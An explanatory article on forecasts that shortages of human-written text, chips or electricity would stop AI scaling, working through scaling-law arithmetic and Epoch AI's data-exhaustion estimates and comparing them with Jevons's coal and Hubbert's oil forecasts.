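# Forecasts that shortages of data, electricity or chips would stop AI scaling

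## How AI training uses data, chips and electricity, and how a forecast of running out is made

Since about 2018, researchers, analysts and company executives have forecast that AI developers would run short of human-written text, processors, memory chips or electricity, and that the growth of the largest AI systems would then slow or stop. These forecasts concern scaling, which means training successive AI models with more computation, more data and usually more parameters (the numbers in a model that training adjusts).

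Developers scale because it has worked. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as its parameters, data and computation grow together. On their fit, ten times the computation lowers the error by about 11 per cent, and lowering it by another 11 per cent requires a further tenfold increase. Anyone who plots inputs growing at that pace against a slowly growing supply will find a year when demand reaches supply.

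### What a training run consumes

A language model learns by predicting text one token at a time, a token being about 0.8 of an English word. The processors compute a prediction, compare it with the token that actually came next, and then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. Kaplan and colleagues counted the arithmetic. The prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward step takes about twice as many. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

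C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP), N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The approximation closely matches real runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's largest model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those numbers is 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Meta gave.

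Meta carried out those operations on 16,000 Nvidia H100 processors, using 30.84 million processor-hours to train this model, according to the survey *A Comprehensive Overview of Large Language Models* (2023, since updated). That is about 80 days if every processor ran throughout, at some 340 trillion operations per second each. Each H100 had 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. At two bytes per parameter, the model alone takes up 810 gigabytes, about ten times what one processor holds, and training requires further working copies. Engineers therefore spread the model over many processors, and a shortage of memory can delay training even when processors are plentiful.

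Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, has estimated the electricity used to train Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. It started from 246 million H100-hours. An H100 processor draws at most 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplied this by 2.03 for switches and other equipment, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by three quarters because average draw is below the peak. The result is about 1.3 kilowatts per processor and 310 gigawatt-hours for the run, at a total cost of roughly $490 million. The starting figure is based on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI calls vague, so the estimate could be well off. Most models need far less electricity. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) puts the main training run of Olmo 3 32B, an openly documented model, at 1.4 gigawatt-hours.

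A grid operator has to supply the load at each moment, so it needs to know a training run's peak load in megawatts, not just its total energy in gigawatt-hours. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025), a study of Brazil and Mexico, calculates the two separately. Peak load is the number of processors times the power of each, plus overhead, while energy also depends on how long the run lasts. On Epoch AI's assumptions, completing 246 million processor-hours in 100 days would take about 100,000 processors and a peak of 175 megawatts. Spreading the same work over 200 days would halve both figures, but total energy use would hardly change. Sudden swings also make the load hard to supply. The Llama 3 paper, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, describes tens of thousands of Meta's processors pausing or restarting together,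 which changed the site's demand by tens of megawatts in an instant.

### How much text a given amount of computation calls for

Under the equation C ≈ 6ND, a developer can spend the same computation on a large model trained on few tokens or a small one trained on many. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) looked for the best split. They trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and found, by three methods of fitting the results, that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion as compute increases. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as their laboratory's earlier Gopher, which was four times larger and was trained on about a fifth as many tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad set of exam questions,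 compared with 60.0 per cent for Gopher.

Chinchilla read 20 tokens for each parameter, and practitioners turned that into a rule of thumb for compute-optimal training, D ≈ 20N. Putting N = D/20 into the first equation gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

D ≈ √(20C/6)

Data needs grow as the square root of compute, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for ten times as much text and a model ten times larger. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs, the largest of their time, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the need for text would grow about 2.2-fold a year.

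A training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the largest that Epoch AI lists, would need about 400 trillion tokens and a model of 20 trillion parameters. Multiplying the FLOP by 20 and dividing by six gives 1.7 × 10²⁹, and the square root of that, 4.1 × 10¹⁴, is the number of tokens. Meta's 15.6 trillion tokens would be 4 per cent of those tokens.

Much of the worry about running out of text depends on this rule. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most additional compute should go into larger models, with data growing only as compute to the power 0.27. If data is scaled up from Gopher with that exponent, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP needs about 6.5 trillion tokens, less than half of what Meta used in 2024. Under the older rule, nobody would have forecast a shortage of text this decade. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the disagreement partly to Kaplan's team not adjusting the training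 schedule to the amount of data, and partly to the small size of most of the earlier test models. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that the 2020 paper left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a large share of small models.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain than the finding that the best model size grows as the square root of compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate the 2022 result, cites several groups that also found that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates. One of those groups found that the best ratio fell when the data were of higher quality. Two papers from 2026 disagree about whether the ratio is constant. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) again finds that the best model size grows as the square root of compute, while *Skaling* (2026), using some of the same experimental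 data, finds that the best number of tokens per parameter declines slowly as compute rises. If *Skaling* is right, and its trend continues far beyond the models it measured, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need roughly 10 to 45 per cent less text than the 20-token rule implies. That difference is meaningful but small compared with the other uncertainties.

Developers also depart from the rule on purpose. A small model is cheaper to serve to users, so a company may overtrain it, which means training it on far more data than the compute-optimal amount. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

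### Calculating the date

Most forecasts of a shortage have the same two parts, a supply that grows slowly and a demand that grows fast. Call the present supply S and its yearly growth factor 1+g, so that g = 0.05 means growth of 5 per cent. Call the present demand D (for text, the size of the largest current datasets) and its yearly growth factor G. After t years the supply is S(1+g)ᵗ and the demand is DGᵗ. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives the crossing date:

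t = ln(S/D) / ln(G/(1+g))

The best-known use of this reasoning is Epoch AI's forecast for text, *Will we run out of data?*, by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022). In the 2024 revision, they estimated that the largest datasets held around 10 trillion tokens, growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, and that the usable stock was about 400 trillion tokens. S/D is then 40. If the stock does not grow, t = ln 40 / ln 2.4, or 4.2 years, which gives 2028. They used probability distributions rather than single numbers, and their median year was also 2028.

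The crossing date depends on the logarithm of the stock, so even a large error in the stock moves the date relatively little. If the true stock is ten times the estimate, the crossing moves by ln 10 / ln 2.4, or about 2.6 years. Villalobos and colleagues' 95 per cent range for raw text on the searchable web ran from 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens, a sixteenfold spread that shifts the crossing by only about three years. They considered supply growth of 0 to 10 per cent a year plausible, and even 10 per cent delays the crossing by only six months.

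Demand growth is where such a forecast is fragile.

| Yearly growth in demand | Years until demand reaches 40 times its present level | Delay if the stock is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 9.1 | 5.7 |
| 2.4x | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 3.7x | 2.8 | 1.8 |

The last row uses a later estimate by Epoch AI of how fast language datasets have been growing. The first row is a hypothetical slowdown, which more than doubles the wait. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that datasets could not keep growing at their historical pace indefinitely, even with unlimited text, because the compute that drives this growth also faces limits. They gave half the weight in their projection to a model in which compute growth slows. A shortage of chips or power would thus postpone a shortage of text.

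### Text, electricity and chips run short in different ways

Training on text does not use it up. A thousand companies can train on the same encyclopedia, and all of them can do so again next year. When forecasters write that the stock of text will be "fully utilized", they mean that a single training run will use all of it. Developers can still reuse that text afterward, but they cannot train the next model on a larger supply of the same kind.

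A power station supplies electricity at a limited rate, and any output that isn't used or stored is lost. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 310 gigawatt-hours, only about one part in 90,000 of yearly American energy use. The difficulty is getting hundreds of megawatts to one site by a given month, through lines that can carry them. A transformer or a permit may be the obstacle even when the country as a whole has power to spare.

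Manufacturing capacity limits how many processors and memory chips factories can make each quarter. The chips work for years, so the total in use grows even when output is flat. If a year's production is sold out, a buyer can wait or outbid someone else. New factories eventually raise output, but not within the quarter in which a shortage appears.

The crossing-date formula suits text best, because the supply of text barely responds to demand. Shortages of electricity or chips raise prices, which pay for new construction. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. When supply grows nearly as fast as demand, the formula's denominator approaches zero and the date becomes almost meaningless. If demand grows 2.4 times a year and supply doubles each year, a tenfold error in the starting supply moves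 the crossing by more than twelve years, compared with 2.6 years if supply is fixed. If supply keeps pace with demand, there is no crossing. A forecast about chips or power therefore depends mainly on how quickly people can build, and historical growth rates are weak evidence of that.

### What has to be known before a forecast can be judged

A forecast of running out needs to specify which input it means. "Data" may refer to public text written by people, to high-quality text only, or to everything a model could learn from, and these differ in size by orders of magnitude. The forecast also needs a date, or a range of dates with a stated level of confidence.

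A forecast also predicts what effect a shortage will have, and most of the confusion arises here. A shortage may only make scaling more expensive, or it may slow scaling or stop it. Evidence that scaling has become more expensive does not show that it will stop. Memory prices can stay high for a year while developers carry out record training runs, and a developer that has used all the public text may continue with something else.

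Nearly every forecast also has conditions attached, typically that present trends continue or that no substitute appears. If a condition fails, the forecast has not come true, but the forecaster's reasoning may still have been sound. Once these points are settled, there are four possible outcomes: the predicted effect happened, it did not happen, it is not yet due, or nobody can check. Villalobos and colleagues cite an estimate that is close to uncheckable. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave a 10 per cent chance that scaling could stagnate for lack of data. As they report it, the estimate has no date, and continued scaling would be consistent with it because he gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance.

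Headlines tend to leave out a forecast's conditions and what it says about the effect on scaling. Villalobos and colleagues wrote that, if trends continued, models would train on datasets roughly equal to the stock of public human text at some point between 2026 and 2032. The shorter claim that AI will run out of data by 2032 omits the "if" and the restriction to public text written by people. It also omits their statement that full use of the text "does not necessarily imply" a limit on scaling at that time. They thought developers would probably get past the shortage with synthetic data (text that models write), learning from other kinds of data, and more efficient training.

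The shortened version does have some basis in the paper. The paper's introduction states that public human text "cannot sustain scaling beyond this decade", and a reader who saw only that sentence could reasonably expect a halt. But the abstract, on the same page, says that synthetic data and other techniques might support further progress.

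## Coal and oil: earlier forecasts that a resource would run out

Long before language models existed, people forecast that fast-growing demand would outrun a limited supply. The best-documented cases are British coal and American oil. In both cases, the forecaster published his numbers, and enough time has passed to check them.

### British coal in 1865

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons, in *The Coal Question*, asked how long Britain could keep increasing its use of coal. Officials had kept full records of national output only since 1854. Jevons compared two years of brisk trade, 1854 and 1861, found growth of 3.7 per cent a year between them, and used 3.5 per cent in his calculations. He used a geologist's estimate that Britain had 83 billion tons of coal within 4,000 feet of the surface.

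At the 1861 rate of use, 83.6 million tons a year, that coal would last about 990 years. Growth changes the answer drastically. If use starts at c and grows by a fraction g each year, the total over n years is

T = c((1+g)ⁿ − 1)/g

Setting c to 83.6 million, g to 0.035 and n to 110 gives 102.7 billion tons, the total Jevons printed for 1861 to 1970. Setting T to 83 billion gives an n of 104 years, so the coal would be gone by about 1965. Having 50% more coal would add only eleven or twelve years. Jevons thought an error of that size would move the date by perhaps a generation, so he considered the exact size of the stock less important than people supposed.

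Jevons's table showed how much coal Britain would burn if growth continued, and he used it to argue that growth could not continue. In the preface to the second edition (1866) he called the mines "literally inexhaustible", but he expected cheap coal to run out. Miners take the easy seams first and then have to dig deeper. The cost of a shaft rises faster than its depth, and investors must risk their capital for years before any coal comes up. Jevons estimated that manufacturers would pay twice as much for fuel if the average depth of the mines reached about 2,000 feet. He expected industry would then move to countries with cheaper coal, above all the United States. He predicted a visible check to growth within a century and thought that high prices might do harm within a lifetime. He thought better engines would not help, because using coal more efficiently would increase the demand for it.

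A reviewer signing as D. A. T. (1906) in the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* found that yearly growth in British coal output had slowed from 3.63 per cent in the decade to 1860 to 2.17 per cent in the decade to 1900. He declared Jevons's prediction verified. Jevons had also expected other countries to overtake Britain, and A. W. Flux noted in his preface to the 1906 edition that Britain had lost its place as the largest coal producer in 1899.

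The slowdown is weaker evidence of scarcity than it looks, because few things grow at 3.5 per cent a year for a century. Flux pointed out that growth had slowed in neighbouring countries too. He argued that coal use rises very quickly while industry and transport are converting to steam, and more slowly afterwards.

British coal output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). On Jevons's hypothetical path, it would have reached 467 million tons by 1911 (a British ton is within 2 per cent of a tonne). In 2025 British mines produced 120,000 tonnes, according to *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), a chapter of the government's digest of energy statistics. About 3.8 billion tonnes of economically recoverable coal remained in the ground. Output had fallen because customers stopped using coal, which met more than 95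 per cent of British energy demand in 1900 and 0.8 per cent in 2025. The country's last coal-fired power station closed in 2024.

Jevons considered and rejected the alternatives to coal. He thought petroleum was distilled from coal and in even shorter supply, and he considered wind and water power too irregular or too local. He called importing coal "a commercial impossibility and absurdity" because he believed that only British coal paid for Britain's other imports. Since 2001 Britain has imported more coal than it has mined. Jevons correctly predicted that coal use could not keep growing as it had, but he was wrong that nothing could replace coal.

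Readers also misunderstood Jevons. Flux complained that two Royal Commissions, appointed in 1866 and 1901, treated his table as a prediction of how much coal Britain would burn and discredited him when actual output fell short. Villalobos and colleagues' forecast for text was misread in the same way when headlines dropped its conditions.

### American oil and the bell-shaped curve

The forecast by M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, has a much better reputation for accuracy than Jevons's, at least for its first half-century. Jevons had extended a growth curve to absurd levels, while Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, wanted to know the shape of the whole curve, including the decline.

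He started from two facts. Production of a finite resource begins at zero and must eventually return to zero. And if P is production per year, the area under a graph of P against time is the total ever produced:

Q = ∫ P dt

An estimate of Q therefore fixes the area under the curve. The forecaster has to draw a curve that follows past production, encloses that area and returns to zero, but many shapes meet those conditions. Hubbert drew his curves by hand and only later gave them an equation, according to *M. King Hubbert and the rise and fall of peak oil theory* (Deming, 2023).

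For the United States, Hubbert took another geologist's estimate of 110 billion barrels on land, raised it to 130 billion because recovery had improved, and added 20 billion for offshore fields. Americans had extracted 52.5 billion of those 150 billion barrels by the start of 1956. A symmetrical production curve peaks when half the oil has been extracted, in this case 75 billion barrels. Extracting another 22.5 billion at 2.4 to 3 billion a year would take eight or nine years, and Hubbert's curve peaked at about 1965.

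He then supposed that his total was 50 billion barrels too low, the equivalent of eight fields the size of East Texas. This delayed the peak only to about 1970. Jevons had likewise found that the size of the stock made little difference to his forecast for coal.

American production did peak in 1970, at 3.5 billion barrels, and by 2008 it had fallen to 1.8 billion. The decline made Hubbert famous, and he deserved much of the credit. Officials at the US Geological Survey had been far more optimistic. Resilience's *Our Petroleum Predicament* lists their early 1960s estimates of the ultimate total as 590 billion barrels or more, which gave no reason to expect a peak in 1970. But Hubbert's correct date came from his larger total, which he had introduced only to see how much an error would matter. He was also less accurate about the height of the peak. *M. King Hubbert, "Peak Oil," and U.S. Energy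 Policy* gives his forecast as around 3 billion barrels a year.

Production rose again after 2008 because drillers had learned to turn a well sideways through a layer of shale and crack the rock with high-pressure fluid, which releases the oil trapped in it. In 2018 the United States produced 4.0 billion barrels, passing its 1970 record. Deming calculates that output in 2019 was more than 13 times what Hubbert's main curve implied for that year. Production has set further records since then. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports in *United States on track for record crude oil production in 2026* (2026) that production averaged 13.7 million barrels a day in 2025, or about 5 billion for the year, and forecasts slightly more for 2026.

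Hubbert's own paper contains an example of how this could happen. Oil production in Illinois peaked twice. Geologists first searched there using the little rock visible at the surface. Within about five years they had found most of what that method could find, and they found nothing new for the next quarter of a century. In 1937 they began a new search with seismographs, and by 1940 the state had reached a second, much higher peak. Hubbert explained this and expected a third cycle from deeper rocks. Yet for the country as a whole he drew a single hump, more like the one he showed for Ohio. Deming points out that Ohio's output in 2019 exceeded its 1890s peak, so Ohio no longer fits a single hump either.

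### World oil and a bet on metals

Hubbert applied the same method to the world. He assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels and a maximum production rate about two and a half times that of the mid-1950s, which put the peak at about 2000. Two petroleum geologists, Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère, revived the argument in 1998 in *The End of Cheap Oil*. According to Deming, they predicted that world production would peak shortly after 2000 and then decline irreversibly. Deming reports that world crude production was 21.7 billion barrels in 1977 and 34 billion in 2018, so Campbell and Laherrère's forecast failed as a prediction of total supply.

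The economist Julian Simon expected such forecasts to fail. He argued that scarcity raises prices, and that high prices lead people to find new supplies and substitutes. In 1980 he bet on this with the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famine for the 1970s. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the basket cost more in 1990 after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if the basket cost less. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

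The result is less decisive than its fame suggests. Ehrlich would have won the same bet if it had started in most other years of the twentieth century. Metal prices swing with recessions, wars and investment booms, so a price change over ten years may reflect the starting year more than scarcity. For the same reason, a few quarters of high prices may not show that AI chips are running out.

### Why the stock kept changing

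A resource is all of a material that exists in the ground, and a reserve is the part that people can extract profitably with existing methods. Hubbert knew the difference and defined his totals as the oil that producers could recover with methods then in use. He treated those totals as fixed, apart from some allowance for error, but they could change when drillers adopted new methods, even if the geology stayed the same.

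Reserves also grow when the price of oil rises, even without new discoveries, because oil that isn't worth producing at $60 a barrel can be worth producing at $84. Producers in the two largest parts of the Permian Basin, the main American oil region, said in a March 2026 survey that they needed $63 to $69 a barrel to cover their costs. The American benchmark price averaged $65 in 2025 and $84 in the first eight months of 2026, and EIA attributes the region's growing output to the higher price.

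Reserves can also shrink without anyone extracting them. Hubbert reported that geologists had cut their estimate of the world's coal from about 6,000 billion tonnes to 2,500 billion, mostly by allowing for coal that miners leave behind and partly by excluding seams that were too thin or deep. The change in Britain was more extreme. Jevons put the country's stock at 83 billion tonnes, and today's figure is 3.8 billion. Mining can explain at most about 47 billion tonnes of that fall, which is what miners would have dug up if they had matched their 1913 record every year from 1865 to 2025. The remaining drop of more than 30 billion tonnes came from people changing their minds about how much coal was there or what was worth digging.

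Falling demand can also produce a bell-shaped curve. Pennsylvania's output of anthracite, a hard coal, rose and fell almost symmetrically, and large amounts remain because buyers turned to other fuels. Deming cites this case against Hubbert, and it is a good objection, because it shows that a peak at the predicted time does not prove the resource was running out.

Deming goes further. He argues that Hubbert's theory was unsound from the start, blames this partly on Hubbert's politics, and says the critics were right. He is too harsh on the forecast and gives some of the critics too much credit, because Hubbert would have been a better guide than they were for a government making plans in 1960. By 2021 Americans had produced 239 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's higher total but well under half of what the Geological Survey's optimists had estimated. American production also declined for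 38 years, as Hubbert had forecast, while imports rose and an Arab embargo helped to quadruple the oil price.

Hubbert's defenders can also say that he was right about conventional oil, the kind that flows to an ordinary well, and wrong only about the total. This defence has some merit, since Hubbert counted other fossil fuels separately and wrote that a peak in petroleum would not necessarily leave the country without liquid fuel. Campbell and Laherrère's supporters make a similar case about world oil. But if a forecast applies only to oil that 1956 methods could reach, motorists and oil companies cannot use it to work out how much oil there will be.

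### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has compared training data to fossil fuel, but the comparison is misleading in one respect. Hubbert's curve for oil production must return to zero because oil can be burned only once. Text can be reused after training, so if a developer had used the whole supply, its datasets would stop growing but would not shrink. Jevons is the better precedent here, since he predicted the end of growth rather than a decline to zero.

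The difference between reserves and resources does apply to text. Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of about 400 trillion usable tokens depends on particular ways of filtering and repeating text from the web. Better methods can enlarge that stock, as better drilling methods enlarged the stock of oil. Higher prices do less to enlarge it, because developers can pay for access to existing text but can't commission new text on the scale of the web. A writer who produces 2,000 words on each of 250 days a year writes about 625,000 tokens, so a trillion new tokens would take 1.6 million such writers a year to produce. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens.

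A curve like Hubbert's requires a fixed total, which processors and electricity don't have. The difficulty with them is how long construction takes, and coal owners faced the same delay. Jevons recorded that the Dukinfield pit took nearly ten years to reach its coal and the one at Monkwearmouth took twenty. But British coal use doubled only every twenty years, so a pit that took ten years to sink opened into a market about 1.4 times as large as when work began. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, a factory that takes three years to build will open into a market nearly 16 times as large.

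This difference in speed is the main reason coal and oil offer only limited reassurance about AI. Demand takes 107 years to increase fortyfold at the growth rate Jevons used, and 49 years at the 7.9 per cent a year that Hubbert measured for early American oil production. Text datasets growing 2.4 times a year increase fortyfold in 4.2 years. Britain had generations to replace coal, and American oil production fell for 38 years before shale reversed the decline. AI developers would need substitutes within a few years to avoid a pause. They have one advantage over drillers, because a new way of preparing data can spread as fast as people can copy the code. That could shorten a text shortage considerably, but it would do little to help a data centre waiting for an electrical transformer.

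## The forecast that human-written text would be used up

After Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers were training their models on too little text, people began to ask how much text there was. In 2022 the blogger nostalgebraist estimated that there was enough good text to train a compute-optimal model only 1.6 times the size of Chinchilla. Epoch AI set out to improve on that estimate and predict when the shortage would come.

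### The 2022 forecast

In *Will we run out of ML data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) gave separate dates for when high-quality text, low-quality text and images would run out. They counted text as high-quality if it had already passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review for scientific papers, years of editing for Wikipedia, or upvotes for web pages shared on Reddit. Low-quality text was a much larger category that included all other online writing and, in the broadest estimate, recorded speech.

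They projected demand in two ways. One continued the past growth of datasets, with language datasets doubling in size about every 16 months. The other calculated the compute-optimal amount of data for the computation that developers would be able to afford. The table gives the median date for each combination as a decimal year, with the 90 per cent interval in brackets.

| Stock | If past growth continues | If data follows compute |
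|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate of the high-quality stock on datasets that developers were already using. Three well-known training collections took about half their text from the web and most of the rest from books, scientific papers, code and news. The team estimated the size of the scarcer sources at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words in digitised books, 0.6 to 1 trillion in papers, and 0.3 to 4.2 trillion in public code. They assumed that these sources made up 30 to 50 per cent of a full high-quality dataset, which gave a total of about 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. The largest dataset in use already held 2 trillion words.

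The method's weak point was that it assumed a fixed mix of sources. Web text could make up no more than 70 per cent of the total, so the supply of books, papers and code limited how much web text could be counted, however much good web text existed.

Five methods of estimating the stock of low-quality text gave central estimates from 96 trillion words to 146,000 trillion. The combined estimate was about 740 trillion, with an interval that spanned a factor of a thousand. The researchers judged that one rich company such as Google could probably collect 100 trillion words, and all the large technology companies together 1,000 trillion. Reaching 10,000 trillion would take a worldwide effort to record people's messages, calls and meetings. If past growth continued, the interval for the date when the text would run out was only eleven years wide, despite the uncertainty about the stock.

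Villalobos and colleagues did not expect scaling to stop at these dates. They called it unrealistic to assume that trends would continue without major gains in data efficiency, and they gave only about a 20 per cent chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. They polled some of Epoch AI's staff and took the geometric mean of the answers, which low answers pull down strongly (5 and 80 per cent would average 20). A reply under *Announcing Epoch's dashboard of key trends and figures* described a "soft consensus at Epoch" that compute would be the bigger obstacle, though its writer admitted that this was more intuition than rigorous research.

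The forecast for high-quality text appeared with several dates. The medians fell in 2024, while the paper's abstract gave exhaustion as "likely before 2026" and its summary gave a range of 2023 to 2027. In *Are We Running Out of Training Data?*, Palazzolo relayed a forecast from Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, that high-quality text would probably run out within the year. The Week's *All-powerful, ever-pervasive AI is running out of internet* gave the date as "as soon as 2026", although 2026 was at the late end of Epoch AI's range.

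The later dates fit the paper's inputs at least as well as the medians do. If the stock starts at 9 trillion words and grows 4.5 per cent a year, and datasets start at 2 trillion words and grow 1.7-fold a year, the datasets become as large as the stock near the end of 2025.

### How 10 trillion tokens became 300 trillion

In June 2024 Villalobos and colleagues replaced the earlier method with an estimate of the size of the web. They first estimated the number of pages in Google's index. They chose 100 words of varying rarity, measured what share of pages in a large web sample contained each one, and checked how many results Google reported for it. For example, if a word occurs on one page in a thousand and Google reports 250 million results, the index holds about 250 billion pages.

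The hundred answers had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95 per cent interval of 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface that the team used, so using the search page instead could halve the estimate.

They put the average page at about 7,000 bytes of text and the average token at about four bytes, so the central values give

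250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

Their published figure for the raw text is 510 trillion. They combined probability distributions rather than single values, which probably explains the difference.

Few developers could collect all of this. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, has about 75 billion unique addresses, less than a third of the estimated index. If its datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, a developer that used only Common Crawl would reach the limit about 1.4 years sooner.

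It is also unclear whether the stock is growing. Earlier researchers tracked the size of Google's index for nine years and found that it fluctuated around a stable average, even as the number of internet users rose. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that old pages may disappear about as fast as new ones arrive, since most studies find that between 2 and 16 per cent of links break each year. Google may also discard less useful pages to keep its index manageable, or the measurements may miss growth outside the West.

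The last step was to adjust the stock of raw text for quality and repetition to get the effective stock. They subtracted text too poor to train on, then raised the estimate because a model can usefully train on good text several times. The result was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. The paper also uses 400 trillion, but the difference moves the crossing by only four months.

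They reckoned that repetition had multiplied their earlier estimate of the stock by two to five. If so, 300 trillion effective tokens would correspond to 60 to 150 trillion tokens of distinct text, or 12 to 29 per cent of the raw web.

The estimate changed from 2022 mostly because other researchers had found that carefully filtered web text could train better models than books and papers. Villalobos and colleagues said this finding raised their estimate of the high-quality stock fivefold. The 2022 figure of 9 trillion words is about 11 trillion tokens. Multiplying that by five for web text and by two to five for repetition gives 110 to 280 trillion. Even the top of that range is slightly below 300 trillion, so their explanation is only approximate.

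The crossing-date formula shows how much time the larger stock bought. This is an illustration and not their full model:

delay = ln(300/10) / ln 2.4 ≈ 3.9 years

That matches the move in the median from 2024 to 2028, but the assumed growth in demand was also revised. The 2022 forecast had language datasets growing about 1.7-fold a year, and at that rate a stock thirty times larger would have delayed the date by 6.4 years. Faster growth in demand cut that delay by about two and a half years.

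The forecast's 80 per cent interval for full use of the stock of human-written text was 2026 to 2032, assuming developers train compute-optimally. Heavy overtraining could bring the date forward to as early as 2025.

After using all the text, a developer could keep enlarging its model without adding data, which Villalobos and colleagues called undertraining. They calculated that the benefit would level off at the equivalent of about a hundredfold increase in compute with unlimited data. Frontier compute has grown about fivefold a year, so that is roughly three years of normal progress. By this calculation, if developers had used all the text by 2028, progress would not plateau until about 2031, although models would become more expensive to run in the meantime.

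In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* called it plausible that developers could exhaust general-purpose public text before 2027. That is earlier than the median date in the 2024 forecast but within its interval. Faster growth in datasets could explain the change. In mid-2024, the effective stock of text was about twenty times as large as the largest disclosed datasets. If datasets grew 3.7-fold a year, as Epoch AI later estimated, they would match the stock in about 2.3 years, in late 2026. Epoch AI still thought developers were unlikely to run out of data for large training runs, because they could turn to synthetic data and to images, audio and video.

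### What people meant by "peak data"

Epoch AI's own researchers sometimes encouraged the idea that using up human text would stall AI progress. In *AI 'gold rush' for chatbot training data could run out*, an Associated Press story published on the day of the revision, O'Brien (2024) quoted one of them, Tamay Besiroglu, as saying, "There is a serious bottleneck here." Besiroglu said developers who ran into limits on data could no longer scale up their models efficiently. O'Brien did not mention that Besiroglu and his co-authors expected developers to find a way round the shortage.

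In December 2024 Sutskever told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak data". He argued that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet, so pretraining (the stage in which a model learns by predicting large amounts of text) would end in its existing form. He did not predict that AI would stop improving, and he pointed to synthetic data, AI agents, and models that do more computation before answering as possible ways forward. His claim about supply fits the stable size of Google's index, but he gave no checkable estimate of the stock of data.

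In January 2025 Musk went further, saying that AI developers had exhausted essentially all human knowledge for training during the previous year and that synthetic data was the only way to add to it. Taken literally, this conflicts with Epoch AI's numbers. The largest training set in its table for 2024 held 18 trillion tokens, about 3.5 per cent of the raw text on the indexed web. Musk's claim is easier to defend if "knowledge" means books, papers and code. The 2022 estimates for those add up to between 1.5 and 7 trillion words, and 18 trillion tokens is about 14 trillion words, so a dataset of that size could have held them all. This doesn't show that any developer had obtained them all, and xAI has not published a list of what it has obtained.

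Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* quotes a later AI Index as reporting that leading researchers were concerned about "peak data" and that data could run out between 2026 and 2032, which are Epoch AI's dates. The commentary adds that growth in AI capability may be approaching a "structural ceiling", which Villalobos and colleagues had not concluded.

Some later warnings about data do not depend on how much web text is left, so they cannot confirm the forecast that it would run out. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* considers whether automating the economy would require millions of recorded examples of people doing every job, which might take years or decades to collect. It concludes that a shortage of these records would slow very rapid AI progress but not prevent it. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI newsletter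 Transformer, is more doubtful about forecasts of a transformation within a year.

### How much text developers have disclosed

Developers of open models, which anyone can download, usually publish the size of their training data. Epoch AI has collected these figures up to August 2025. The last column compares each dataset with the estimated effective stock of 300 trillion tokens.

| Model and developer | Release | Trillions of tokens | Share of 300 trillion |
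|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, Meta | April 2024 | 15 | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, Meta | July 2024 | 16 | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 | 5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick, Meta | April 2025 | 30 | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B, Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 | 12% |
| Kimi K2, Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 | 5% |
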